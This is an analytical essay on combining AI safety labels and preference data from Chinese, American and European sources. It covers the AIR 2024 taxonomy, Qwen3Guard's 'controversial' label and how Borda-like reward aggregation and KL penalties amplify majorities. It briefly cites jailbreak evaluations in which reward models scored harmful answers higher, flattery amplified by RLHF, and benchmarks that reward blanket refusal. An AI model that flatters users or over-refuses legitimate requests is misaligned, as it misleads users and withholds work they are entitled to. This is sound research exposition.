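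Oesterling and colleagues infer each annotator's rules from their labels, because asking for reasons is expensive and people often explain their own decisions badly. They use what they call annotator policy models. They start with a list of factual features, such as "mentions a weapon" or "the model changes the subject", and have a language model record which ones appear in each conversation. A simple program then looks for combinations of features that predict when a particular annotator says "unsafe". For example, a rule might label a conversation unsafe if the user states a falsehood as fact and the model changes the subject. If none of the annotator's rules applies, the program predicts "safe".

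Because every annotator's rules use the same list of features, researchers can compare them directly. In one test, they told GPT-4o to label data as if weapons were acceptable, and then as if drugs were. The method recovered the difference from the labels alone. However, when five language models labelled conversations about drugs and weapons, the inferred rules matched 71% to 83% of each model's labels, but only 47% to 78% of its "unsafe" labels.

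The researchers then applied the method to DICES-350, in which 123 Americans rated the same 350 conversations. Annotators were told to judge the chatbot's last reply, but some mistakenly marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot answered safely. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging the user, and the guideline did not make clear whether changing the subject was good enough.

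Raters' labels sometimes differed by demographic group. When a user insisted that the Earth was flat, the chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and asked about Mount Everest. Most millennial raters considered this unsafe, while most older raters accepted it. That may reflect different values, but Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows what people disagree about but not why. Unclear rules are also hard to separate from differences in values, because clarifying a rule usually means choosing between the values.

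A majority vote gives every label the same weight, whatever the reason behind it. Suppose six of ten annotators mark a reply unsafe, so the majority label is "unsafe". Three of the six mistakenly judged the user's question instead of the reply, two thought the chatbot should not have changed the subject, and one found the whole topic offensive. If the first three correct their labels, the majority label becomes "safe" by seven votes to three. If the developer then rules that changing the subject is acceptable, the only remaining objection is to the topic, and that is the only one of the six that clearly concerns values.

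When Chinese and American labels conflict, the developer needs to know whether the annotators misread a translation, interpreted a vague category differently or hold different views. Treating every conflict as cultural would keep mistaken labels in the dataset as if they reflected real differences in values.

### Whose view a label records

Everyone in D3CODE gave their own opinion, even those who saw the definition. Annotators working under China's GB/T 45654 have to apply the provider's rules instead, so an annotator who thinks an accurate account of Tiananmen is harmless may still have to mark it unsafe.

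Suppose half the annotators privately consider the account harmful. Under the rule, 98% of them mark it unsafe, and so do 95% of the rest. An "unsafe" label then raises the chance that the annotator who gave it considers the account harmful from 50% to only 51%. If annotators had been free to give their own views, and 90% of each group had done so, the same label would raise that chance to 90%.

A label made under a state standard is therefore good evidence of what the standard requires, or at least of how a provider interprets it, but weak evidence of what people in China think. Even an open survey might not reveal their real views, because some would be afraid to answer honestly on such a sensitive subject.

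The same reasoning applies to American companies. A label that follows OpenAI's Model Spec reflects what OpenAI wants. Anthropic's early crowdworkers mostly decided for themselves what was harmful, so their labels reflected more of their own opinions.

A developer who wants a model to meet Chinese rules needs labels made under those rules, and the personal opinions of people in China would be a poor substitute. If the goal is instead to represent Chinese people, the developer does need those opinions, collected from far more than the 100 to 190 people in D3CODE and about texts in Chinese. Giving more weight to labels made under the state standard would make the model follow the Chinese government more closely, whether or not the Chinese public agrees.

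## Reconciling category lists and safe/unsafe labels

A developer has to decide which categories of harm match before it can combine labels from China, the United States and Europe. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* is the best-documented attempt to do this for all three. Its taxonomy contains 314 categories from eight government policies and 16 company policies.

The taxonomy is now partly out of date. Its only American government source was President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Longer lists have since appeared, such as *Poly-Guard* (2025), which has more than 400 categories and is not the PolyGuard dataset used for CHILLGuard. But anyone merging lists today faces the same choices the AIR researchers did.

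### From 24 policies to 314 categories

The researchers read each policy line by line, grouped passages about the same risk and reworded them. They avoided language models because these might have invented content. OpenAI, for example, prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional, while Google's policy for its Gemma models prohibited practising any profession without a licence. The researchers put both under "advice in heavily regulated industries". Only Google mentioned accounting and government services, so these became separate entries in that category.

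The list has four levels, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories, and differences between countries are easiest to see in the lower levels. "Disrupting social order", on the third level, includes subverting state authority and damaging state interests. Of the companies, only DeepSeek and Baidu prohibited it, and the researchers did not find it in any policy from outside China. "Deterring democratic participation" includes discouraging people from voting and misrepresenting who may vote. OpenAI was the only company to cover it, and the researchers associate it with American and European approaches.

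Calling for an end to one-party rule and lying about who may vote both fall under the second-level category "political usage". A developer who trained a guard model on the 16 second-level categories would teach it to treat these two acts as the same kind of harm.

The number of entries for a harm can also mislead. The researchers combined each way of violating privacy with each type of sensitive data, which produced 72 entries, and a similar method produced 60 for discrimination. Together these make up 42% of the list. If a developer collected 100 examples for every entry, 13,200 of the 31,400 examples would concern privacy or discrimination, even though nobody decided that these harms deserved that share of the training data.

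### How many categories do the three jurisdictions share?

AIR 2024 reports that government policies in China, the United States and the EU share seven third-level categories, but then lists ten. *AIR-BENCH 2024*, by a largely overlapping team (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), turned the taxonomy into a test for language models. It also reports seven shared categories, but names six headings that cover eight categories.

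| Category | Listed as shared in AIR 2024 | Listed as shared in AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Automated decision-making | Yes | Yes |
| Unsafe autonomous operation of systems | Yes | Yes |
| Advice in heavily regulated industries | Yes | Yes |
| Misrepresentation | Yes | Yes |
| Unauthorised privacy violations | Yes | Yes |
| Types of sensitive data | Yes | Yes |
| Discriminatory activities | Yes | Yes |
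| Protected characteristics | No | Yes |
| Unfair market practices | Yes | No |
| Violating specific types of rights | Yes | No |
| Other unlawful or criminal activities | Yes | No |

Exactly seven categories appear on both lists. These may be the seven the researchers meant, although neither work explains the discrepancy.

The choice of sources matters more than the miscount, because a shared list may omit a harm that the countries agree on if the researchers didn't read the relevant law. Neither list includes child sexual abuse material, although China, the United States and the EU all punish it. The researchers' European sources were the AI Act and the GDPR, not the 2011 directive on such images. A developer who kept only the ten shared categories would leave out child sexual abuse material but include unfair market practices.

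The legal weight of a source matters too. The researchers found 23 categories in the two European laws, but many came from recitals, the non-binding passages that explain a law's purpose. Only seven had mandatory requirements in the AI Act.

### Four ways to combine the verdicts

Even after their categories are matched, sources can label the same text differently. Suppose one source applies the Chinese standard, another marks as unsafe only what American law forbids, and a third marks only what German law forbids publishing. A developer could mark a text unsafe if any source does (the union), only if all do (the intersection), or if most do. The developer could also create a broad category, here "harmful accounts of history", and mark everything in it unsafe.

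| Text | China | US | Germany | Union | Intersection | Majority | Broad category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter threatening to kill a neighbour | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Not affected |
| Essay denying the Holocaust | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Accurate account of the Tiananmen killings | Unsafe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
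| Coming-out advice for a teenager | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Not affected |

Taking the union of the unsafe labels applies the strictest-rule approach to training data, and adding a source can only make the result stricter. Taking the intersection labels an item unsafe only if every source does, so the essay denying the Holocaust is labeled safe because American law protects it.

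The result of a majority vote depends on how many datasets the developer has from each country, so it is less of a compromise than it looks. If the developer adds two more Chinese datasets that follow the same standard, the label on the accurate account of Tiananmen changes to unsafe by three votes to two, although no country has changed its rules.

The choice of rule can affect a large share of the labels. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 texts, all three sources mark 1,000 as unsafe, exactly two mark another 300, and only one marks another 900. The merged dataset would contain 2,200 unsafe texts under the union, 1,300 under the majority and 1,000 under the intersection.

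Majority voting has an advantage when annotators make random mistakes. If each source independently misses 10% of death threats, the intersection misses about 27% of them and the majority vote misses 2.8%. But a majority vote also overrules a minority that labelled correctly under different rules.

Labels are harder to reconcile when one source lacks a category. Suppose the American and German sources mark a post that lies about who may vote as unsafe, while the Chinese source has no category for election deception. If the developer treats the blank as "safe", the post is safe under the intersection, but if the developer leaves the Chinese source out, it is unsafe. Treating blanks as "safe" is convenient, but it counts the Chinese annotators as disagreeing with the others on a question they were never asked.

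Zeng and colleagues in effect used the union. They wrote 5,694 risky prompts covering all 314 categories and scored 22 models by refusal rate. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet refused 89% and Databricks's DBRX Instruct refused 15%. Refusing to help subvert state authority raises a model's score just as refusing to help with hacking does, even though AIR 2024 describes Chinese pressure on companies to avoid the topic of subverting state authority as censorship. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that refusing everything may not be ideal because jurisdictions differ. They also publish separate results for Chinese, American and European rules, which was possible only because they had recorded where each category came from.

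### When a broad category absorbs a narrow one

A broad category usually has the same effect as the union but makes the conflict harder to see. In the example, the Chinese and German sources object to different accounts of history. Once one category covers both objections, an annotator applying it might also reject an essay that plays down a colonial massacre, though none of the sources had marked such an essay.

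This happened to some extent in AIR 2024. "Celebrating suffering" is one of the most widely shared categories, appearing in 12 of the 13 sets of company policies, but this is partly because the name groups different rules together. The French company Mistral prohibited denying well-documented atrocities such as the Holocaust, DeepSeek and Baidu prohibited "beautifying and whitewashing" war or aggression, and the Canadian company Cohere prohibited belittling victims.

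Mo and colleagues did something similar when they merged nine datasets. They first reduced the original categories to 19, then combined those that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination, to reach 15. One of the 15 is "Controversial Topics & Politics", which almost certainly comes from BeaverTails, the Peking University dataset whose guideline classifies strong political opinions as unsafe. In the merged dataset, 327 samples are labelled unsafe for this reason alone. American models or human adjudicators made the new judgments during relabelling, but politics remained a category of harm.

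### How Qwen3Guard finds "controversial" content

A developer can add a third label instead of forcing every conflict into "safe" or "unsafe". Alibaba's guard model Qwen3Guard labels content "controversial" if its harmfulness depends on context or is open to disagreement across applications. People and models had labelled few such examples, so the Qwen Team derived the label from disagreements between classifiers.

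The team began with more than 1.19 million examples, some labelled by people and others by Alibaba's own models. The procedure then had five steps:

1. Divide the examples at random into two equal halves, A and B.
2. Train two versions of the classifier on half A, one with extra safe examples and the other with extra unsafe ones, so that one is stricter than the other.
3. Use both to label half B, and mark an example "controversial" if they disagree.
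4. Repeat the process in the other direction, training on B and labelling A.
5. Divide the data again and use a larger Alibaba model, Qwen3-32B, to help correct the remaining mistakes.

Changing the mix of safe and unsafe examples works because a classifier learns how common unsafe content is as well as what it looks like. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of each gives a prompt a 60% chance of being unsafe, or odds of 3 to 2. Doubling the safe examples halves the odds to 3 to 4, or 43%, so the classifier calls the prompt safe. Doubling the unsafe examples instead raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%.

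In this simplified model, the two classifiers disagree about every prompt whose original probability of being unsafe was between 33% and 67%. If the team quadrupled the examples instead of doubling them, the range would widen to 20–80%. The team can therefore make more or less content "controversial" by changing the mix. It did not publish its ratios, which it chose using a validation set.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* appears to contradict itself about which mix produces the stricter classifier. It first describes an experiment in which doubling the safe examples made the model more permissive, as expected from the arithmetic, but then says the strict classifier was trained with extra safe examples. The team probably swapped the two descriptions by mistake. This would not affect which examples became "controversial", because that depends only on whether the classifiers disagreed.

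A bigger limitation is that both classifiers learned from the same labels. If Alibaba's models had consistently marked accurate accounts of Tiananmen as unsafe, both classifiers would probably do so too, and the procedure would not label the accounts "controversial", however strongly Americans or Europeans disagreed. The procedure finds examples near the boundary of one policy, but different policies may conflict on other examples.

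Including several languages in the dataset does not solve this problem. About 3% of the examples are in German and another 3% in French, but the team used machine translation to expand the data into 15 additional languages, and the label on a translated example still reflects the judgment made about the original text.

### What counts as politically sensitive?

Qwen3Guard's "politically sensitive topics" category is much narrower than its name suggests, because it covers only demonstrably false information. An essay arguing for Taiwan's independence expresses an opinion, so it would not qualify unless it also contained false claims. The pension comment from the first section would not qualify either.

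An accurate account of Tiananmen should also count as safe, but the definition does not specify who decides what is "demonstrably untrue". A Chinese annotator who relies on official history might judge it differently from an American who relies on eyewitness reports and diplomatic records.

The rules for prompts are broader. The Qwen Team wants the guard to identify both questions that raise potentially harmful topics and questions meant to draw out an unsafe answer. A neutral question about June 1989 spreads no false information, but an annotator could still flag it because of its topic.

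Alibaba's test of Chinese political content has 1,412 prompts, 862 of them marked harmful. The largest Qwen3Guard model's F1 score is 88.6 in strict mode, which treats prompts labelled "controversial" as unsafe, and 72.3 in loose mode, which treats them as safe. The drop means that the guard labelled many of the harmful prompts "controversial" rather than "unsafe". A Chinese provider could therefore block them in strict mode while a foreign company using the same guard in loose mode let them through.

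The six American guard models in the comparison scored between 5.7 and 19.8. Without the individual prompts, we can't tell how many of their apparent mistakes involved false claims and how many involved opinions that Alibaba's annotators considered harmful.

### Three American datasets, two opposite settings

American datasets also conflict with one another. The following are the largest Qwen3Guard model's F1 scores on prompts from three of them.

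| Dataset | Who made it | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | University of California researchers | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | OpenAI | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | Nvidia | 91.4 | 76.0 |

The guard matches the labels in ToxicChat and OpenAI's dataset much better when it lets controversial prompts through, and Nvidia's labels much better when it blocks them. All three datasets come from the United States, so differences in national law cannot explain this. A developer who merged only American data would still have to decide whose boundary between safe and unsafe to use.

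Some of the conflict comes from different ideas about what a prompt filter is for. The Qwen Team suggests that some dataset builders allow borderline prompts because they expect the chatbot to answer them safely, while others want to block these prompts before they reach the chatbot. Consistent with this, the team found that labels differ more between datasets for prompts than for answers.

A guard model with only two labels has to apply one standard somewhere between strict and loose. When the team trained a smaller version without the "controversial" label, it scored 71.1 on ToxicChat and 86.1 on Aegis. A model of the same size with the label scored 80.9 on ToxicChat in loose mode and 90.9 on Aegis in strict mode.

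However, this improvement depends on knowing which mode to use. The Qwen Team reports an average of 90.0 for its largest model across seven English prompt tests, but it chose the better mode for each test. Using either mode throughout gives an average of about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard-Qwen, a rival without switchable modes. A company screening live conversations has no benchmark labels to use in choosing a mode.

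### What a third label leaves out

The "controversial" label lets a later developer see that a verdict was uncertain and treat it differently, but it does not record who would disagree, in which direction or why.

Suppose the pension comment is "controversial" because Chinese reviewers reject it and OpenAI's rules allow it. The disagreement is reversed for a message that uses students' fears about unemployment to persuade them to support a government policy. OpenAI prohibits political persuasion tailored to a particular group, but none of the 31 Chinese risks clearly covers the message.

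Strict mode blocks both texts, and loose mode allows both. Neither setting follows the Chinese rules, which would block only the pension comment, or OpenAI's, which would block only the message to students. A single switch can reproduce both sets of rules only when one set is stricter about everything. Otherwise the developer needs a separate verdict from each.

Other third labels look similar but mean something else. Nvidia's Aegis uses "needs caution" for ambiguous content, according to *GSPR* (2025). *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads a policy at run time, scores an answer from one to three on both rule-breaking and practical danger, and labels a total of four "borderline". An answer that seriously breaks a rule but endangers nobody therefore gets the same label as a dangerous answer that the rules barely cover. Under Chinese rules, an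 accurate account of Tiananmen might well be a serious but harmless violation of this kind.

"Disputed" has yet another meaning in the Chinese safety test reported in *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The test covers 37,660 answers from four Chinese models to prompts based on an internal safety policy. SparkShieldLab's dataset description, *C-SafeQA*, defines a disputed answer as one that nobody can judge conclusively. Only 465 answers (1.2%) received the label, and 365 of these came from two tricks that put the prompt or the answer in code. None came from a plainly worded prompt. The label therefore seems to mark mostly answers that were hard to read or interpret, not conflicts between values.

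Labelling also removed some disagreements before they reached the dataset. Yang and colleagues first had three models label each answer: DeepSeek-V4-Pro from China, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 from the United States. If the labels differed, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reviewed the answer. Human experts then checked 40% of the two-to-one splits, and Opus's label was final for the rest. If DeepSeek had been outvoted by the two American models, a third American model would often have chosen the final label. The published records contain the final label but not the three original votes.

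In one of the team's examples, a user asked for a Chinese translation of a French sentence that called smoking one of life's pleasures and said that talk of its dangers only creates panic. The model translated it accurately. The final label was "unsafe" because the translation repeated a harmful message without correcting it. Many American or European annotators would probably consider an accurate translation safe, but the record does not mark the label as disputed.

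These differences matter once someone merges the labels. To compare guard models, SparkShieldLab converts Qwen3Guard's "controversial", which refers to differences between policies, into "disputed", which refers to answers that nobody could classify. Yang and colleagues then test the guard with "disputed" counted first as safe and then as unsafe. On prompts that use tricks to get past safeguards, the switch to unsafe raises the share of unsafe answers it catches from 45.4% to 60.2% and the false alarm rate from 6.8% to 14.9%.

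Training can also erase the distinction between a third label and "unsafe". When the Qwen Team used its guard model as the only source of reward for a chatbot, controversial and unsafe answers both earned 0, so training discouraged them equally.

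## What one reward score does with conflicting preferences

When a developer merges preference datasets without labeling the source of each record, the reward model has to fit conflicting judgments with a single score for each answer.

Suppose a user asks what happened in Beijing in June 1989, and the merged dataset compares a full critical account of the killings with a refusal. Of every 100 records, 60 prefer the refusal and 40 prefer the account. If the reward model gives the refusal a probability P of winning, its average penalty is:

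−0.6 ln(P) − 0.4 ln(1 − P)

This is lowest when P is 0.6. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the refusal's score must then be ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the account's.

The gap would be the same if all the annotators had been undecided and picked the refusal 60% of the time. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this research, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that one comparison per annotator is not enough to distinguish indifferent people from people split into two determined camps. A reward model trained on one source that always prefers refusal and another that never does will therefore give the same scores as one trained on data from mildly uncertain annotators.

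### When a compromise is available

Now add a third answer, a short neutral account, and suppose that three sources rank the answers as follows.

| Source's guideline | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the topic as off limits | Refusal | Short neutral account | Full critical account |
| Favours complete answers | Full critical account | Short neutral account | Refusal |
| Favours neutrality | Short neutral account | Full critical account | Refusal |

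The Borda count is a voting rule that gives each option a point for every option ranked below it. Here first place earns two points, second place one, and third place none. If the sources supply 40%, 40% and 20% of the records, the short account scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. The table gives the scores for three sets of shares.

| Shares of the records | Full account | Short account | Refusal | Winner |
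|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | Short account |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.2 | Refusal |
| 52%, 38%, 10% | 0.86 | 1.10 | 1.04 | Short account |

The annotators' preferences are the same in the first and second rows. Only the amount of data changes, and that determines whether a short account or a refusal gets the highest score. If the sources began with 40,000, 40,000 and 20,000 records, doubling the first to 80,000 would tie the two answers. Any further records from that source, which a developer might add simply because they were cheap, would give refusal the higher score.

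### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, under certain conditions, a reward model's scores rank answers in the same order as the Borda count, even though the model does not add up points. The proof concerns hidden context, their term for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the model's input, such as an annotator's income or the source of an unmarked record.

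Halpern and colleagues give a short version of the proof. At the best fit, a small change to any one reward score must leave the total penalty unchanged, which requires each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over the answers it is compared with, to equal its actual win rate in the data. An answer's average win rate is its Borda score on a different scale. Since a higher reward score always means a higher predicted win rate, the answer with the highest Borda score also has the highest reward score.

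With shares of 40%, 40% and 20%, the best-fitting scores are about 0.27 for the short account, 0 for the full account and −0.27 for the refusal. The model predicts that the short account beats the refusal 63% of the time and beats the full account 57% of the time. The actual figure is 60% in both cases, so the model gets each pair slightly wrong but matches the average.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give every answer whatever score fits best. It also assumes a small penalty on large scores, which ensures that a best fit always exists. Real datasets are finite and compare some pairs far more often than others, and a real reward model cannot change one score without changing others. The Borda count is therefore a good guide to the method's target, but a particular reward model may depart from it.

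Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the language model directly on the preference records, without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that DPO has the same aggregation problem, because it still uses an implicit reward and has no theory of whose preferences count.

### What the count favours

Borda favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Halpern and colleagues mention the standard criticism that this rewards blandness. In the third row of the table, 52% of the records rank refusal first and the other 48% rank it last, so the short account wins because no record ranks it last.

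The result can also depend on how the developer prepares the data. Many developers first take a majority vote on each pair of answers and train on the winners. Halpern and colleagues explain that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. With shares of 52%, 38% and 10%, refusal wins both of its contests, so taking the majority vote first would change the winner from the short account to the refusal.

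The choice of answers to compare can also change which answer scores highest. Suppose the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, so that refusal leads the short account by 1.2 points to 1.1. The developer then generates two paraphrases of the full account and has annotators compare all five answers. The short account now leads the refusal by 2.5 points to 2.4. The change comes entirely from the source that favours neutrality, which used to rank the short account two places above the refusal and now ranks it four places above, because the two paraphrases fall in between. The other two sources still rank the short account and the refusal one place apart. This is a realistic risk because language models often produce paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but somebody still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count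 as duplicates.

A source can also gain by misreporting its preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn, so anyone who writes a labelling guideline knowing that others will merge the data has a reason to exaggerate. With shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, the source that favours complete answers gets a refusal, its least preferred outcome. If its annotators falsely ranked the short account first, the short account would rise to 1.4 points and win. The source that forbids the topic could respond by falsely ranking the short account last, which would return refusal to first place.

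### How training turns 60% into 98%

A score gap of 0.41 looks small, but the next stage of training can make it decisive. Return to the dataset with two answers and 60% of the votes for refusal. Let q be the share of refusals before training and p the share afterwards. Training looks for the value of p that maximises:

p × ln 1.5 − k × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The first term is the reward gained by refusing. The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting behaviour, and k sets how heavily the developer penalises that movement. At the maximum, a small change in p brings no further gain, which gives:

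p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × 1.5^(1/k)

If the model starts out refusing half the time, q/(1 − q) is 1. With a penalty of 0.1, the odds of refusal become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the optimal model refuses 98.3% of the time.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the general formula and puts the usual penalty between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows how often the optimal model gives the majority's answer, again assuming the starting model is equally likely to give each answer.

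| Votes for the majority's answer | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | Almost 100% |

The same thing happens with three answers. If the shares are 60%, 30% and 10% and the penalty is 0.1, a model that started with all three equally likely would refuse about 80% of the time and give the short account about 20% of the time. It would give the full account less than 0.1% of the time, although 30% of the records ranked it first.

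These figures assume that the reward model fits the votes exactly, that training reaches its optimum, and that the model chooses only among the listed answers. The assumption of an even start matters most. A model that originally refused 5% of the time would refuse 75% of the time after training, while one that started at 0.1% would reach only about 5%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports the same pattern for flattery, where a model that is already confident in its answer changes very little. What the model learned before preference training therefore also affects which norm prevails.

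The calculation also assumes that training uses the raw scores. DeepSeek-R1's procedure divides each answer's advantage by the spread of scores in its group. If there are only two kinds of answer and nothing else affects their scores, this division cancels the size of the gap between their scores, so a 51% majority has as strong an effect on training as a 99% majority.

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show that the distortion comes from the KL penalty, so it persists even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, minority views almost disappear. Stopping training early reduces the effect but doesn't remove its cause.

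A developer also cannot easily change the weights afterwards. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that, when the penalty is small, a model trained on one weighting of several criteria performs worse under another weighting that favours a different answer. A customer who wanted the sources to count equally could not get the full account from a model that had almost stopped producing it.

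The KL penalty keeps a model close to its starting point and keeps its answers varied, and Slocum and colleagues separate these two effects. With the right setting, a 60–40 split in preferences produces a 60–40 mixture of answers. That might suit a question about the best way to reduce inequality. But a chatbot that refused six users out of ten and told the other four about the killings would break both a rule that forbids the account and a rule that requires it.

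### Sources that cover different prompts

Merged preference datasets can combine opposite norms without containing contradictory records, so a developer who searches for conflicting labels can miss the disagreement. Suppose a Chinese source has 3,000 pairs about Chinese politics in which the preferred answer is always the one less critical of the government, and an American source has 7,000 pairs about American politics in which it is always the more critical one.

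A crude reward model might measure only how critical an answer is of a government. If 70% of its 10,000 training comparisons favoured the more critical answer, it would give the more critical answer a 70% chance of winning a comparison about Tiananmen, even though every training comparison about China favoured the less critical one.

A reward model that also detects which country an answer concerns could fit all 10,000 records. But neither source covers criticism of Vietnam's government. The model's score for such criticism would depend on whether it had learned to treat Vietnam more like China or the United States, and nobody would have decided which.

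Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which has separate helpfulness and harmlessness parts, provides a real example. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each part and a third on both, then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each test paired a safe answer with a harmful one.

| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy at judging helpfulness |
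|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model judges helpfulness almost as well as the first, but it scores the harmful answer higher in a quarter of the jailbreaks. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute this to the Borda count. Generalisation probably contributed too, since the workers on the two tasks wrote very different prompts and few answers can have received votes on both criteria. A jailbreak resembles an ordinary request in some ways and a harmful one in others, so the reward model had to apply the rule it had learned for one or the other.

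### Sources that the model can recognise

The Borda result applies only to context that the reward model cannot detect. If the Chinese source is entirely in Chinese and the American source entirely in English, the model can identify each record's source from its language. It can then score the full account of Tiananmen low in Chinese and high in English, and fit both sources almost perfectly.

Adapting answers to a user's group can serve people better than applying a single norm. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example in which two groups of equal size each value a different answer at 1 and the other at 0. Any model that treats everyone alike achieves an average value of one half, while a model that can see which group a user belongs to achieves 1.

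But language doesn't reliably indicate jurisdiction. Users in Taiwan, Singapore and California would get the Chinese norm if they wrote in Chinese, and someone in Beijing would get the American norm by switching to English. The model could then fail China's tests, which cover every language a service supports. A German-language source would be just as ambiguous, since Germany and Austria have different laws on mocking religion.

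Style can reveal the source too. If one source consists of machine-translated prompts and the other of casual messages from American crowdworkers, the reward model might apply the first source's norm to anyone who writes stiff English. Answer length is another possible clue. *MPO* (2025), which describes a method for extending safety training across languages, notes that unsafe answers are often longer than safe ones. If that were true of only one source, the reward model could learn to apply that source's rules to long answers.

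There is little direct evidence on how often reward models learn separate norms in this way. In *MPO*'s experiments, the reward signal from the model's dominant language improved safety in other languages, while signals from Arabic, Bengali and Swahili did not. This suggests the signal's quality varies by language, but the experiments don't test whether the model applies different ideas of harm.

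Ordinary testing would not reveal that a reward model had learned to tell the sources apart. Suppose a developer sets aside 1,000 pairs, half from each source, on which the sources always disagree. A model that could not tell the sources apart would get about 500 right, and the developer would notice. One that could would get nearly all 1,000 right, so the developer would see no sign of a conflict.

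A model can match the overall average even when it has learned the wrong norm for each group. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size, one choosing an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that reversed the two rates would still match the overall average of 50%. A developer therefore has to test the same questions separately in each language, preferably in varied styles.

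### When the sources agree

Social choice theory is the study of how to combine conflicting preferences. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should use it when people's feedback differs. One of its basic requirements, unanimity, is that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer should score higher.

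Bradley-Terry training meets this requirement when every answer can have its own score, but may not when the reward model has to generalise. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that it can fail for linear reward models, which add up an answer's features with a fixed weight for each.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a small example in which a reward model misranks two answers even though there is only one annotator, and so no disagreement. The model scores three answers on two features, which can be called tone and accuracy, and there is a limit on how large the weights can be. The annotator cares more about accuracy than tone. One answer has a much better tone than the other two, which are nearly identical. Of those two, the annotator prefers the one that is slightly more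 accurate and has a slightly worse tone. But two of the three comparisons involve a large difference in tone, so the best fit puts almost all the weight on tone, and the model ranks the two similar answers the wrong way round.

Disagreement between annotators limits how large a reward model's weights can grow, because the model incurs a heavy penalty when it scores two responses far apart and an annotator prefers the lower-scored one. In a merged dataset, this could affect even the harms that China, the United States and Europe all recognise. If the dataset contained thousands of comparisons about political tone and only a few about subtle threats, the model might misjudge a threat that every source had labelled correctly.

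A more complex reward model does not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and with simple neural networks of any fixed width greater than one. Their proofs don't establish how often these failures occur in practice.

They also show that a developer may be able to fix the problem by changing which comparisons it uses, without a new training method. In an idealised setting where comparisons cover every direction of difference equally and all differences are the same size, linear reward models satisfy unanimity under suitable assumptions, but they can still contradict the majority. A real merge is far from this ideal because each source collected comparisons for its own purposes.

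Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, take the comparisons as given. They add a small correction to each answer's linear score and look for the smallest corrections that satisfy unanimity and, as far as possible, the majority's preferences. The corrections cannot carry over to new answers, so a chatbot's developer could use only the linear part. On real data from a deliberation exercise, that part produced 16.12% fewer violations than ordinary linear Bradley-Terry training. Violations therefore occur outside constructed examples, and this method does not remove most of them.

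### How much value can be lost

Preference records show which answer people chose, but not how much the choice mattered to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families. Most users find information about a grant for poorer students a minor nuisance and prefer not to see it. For a few, the grant could make college affordable, but their votes count no more than anyone else's. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking of answers by their average value to users from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

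In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much average value people could lose. They assume that each person assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1, and is more likely to pick the answer they value more when the difference is large. Distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the trained model delivers, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that people could get as little as half the best achievable average value.

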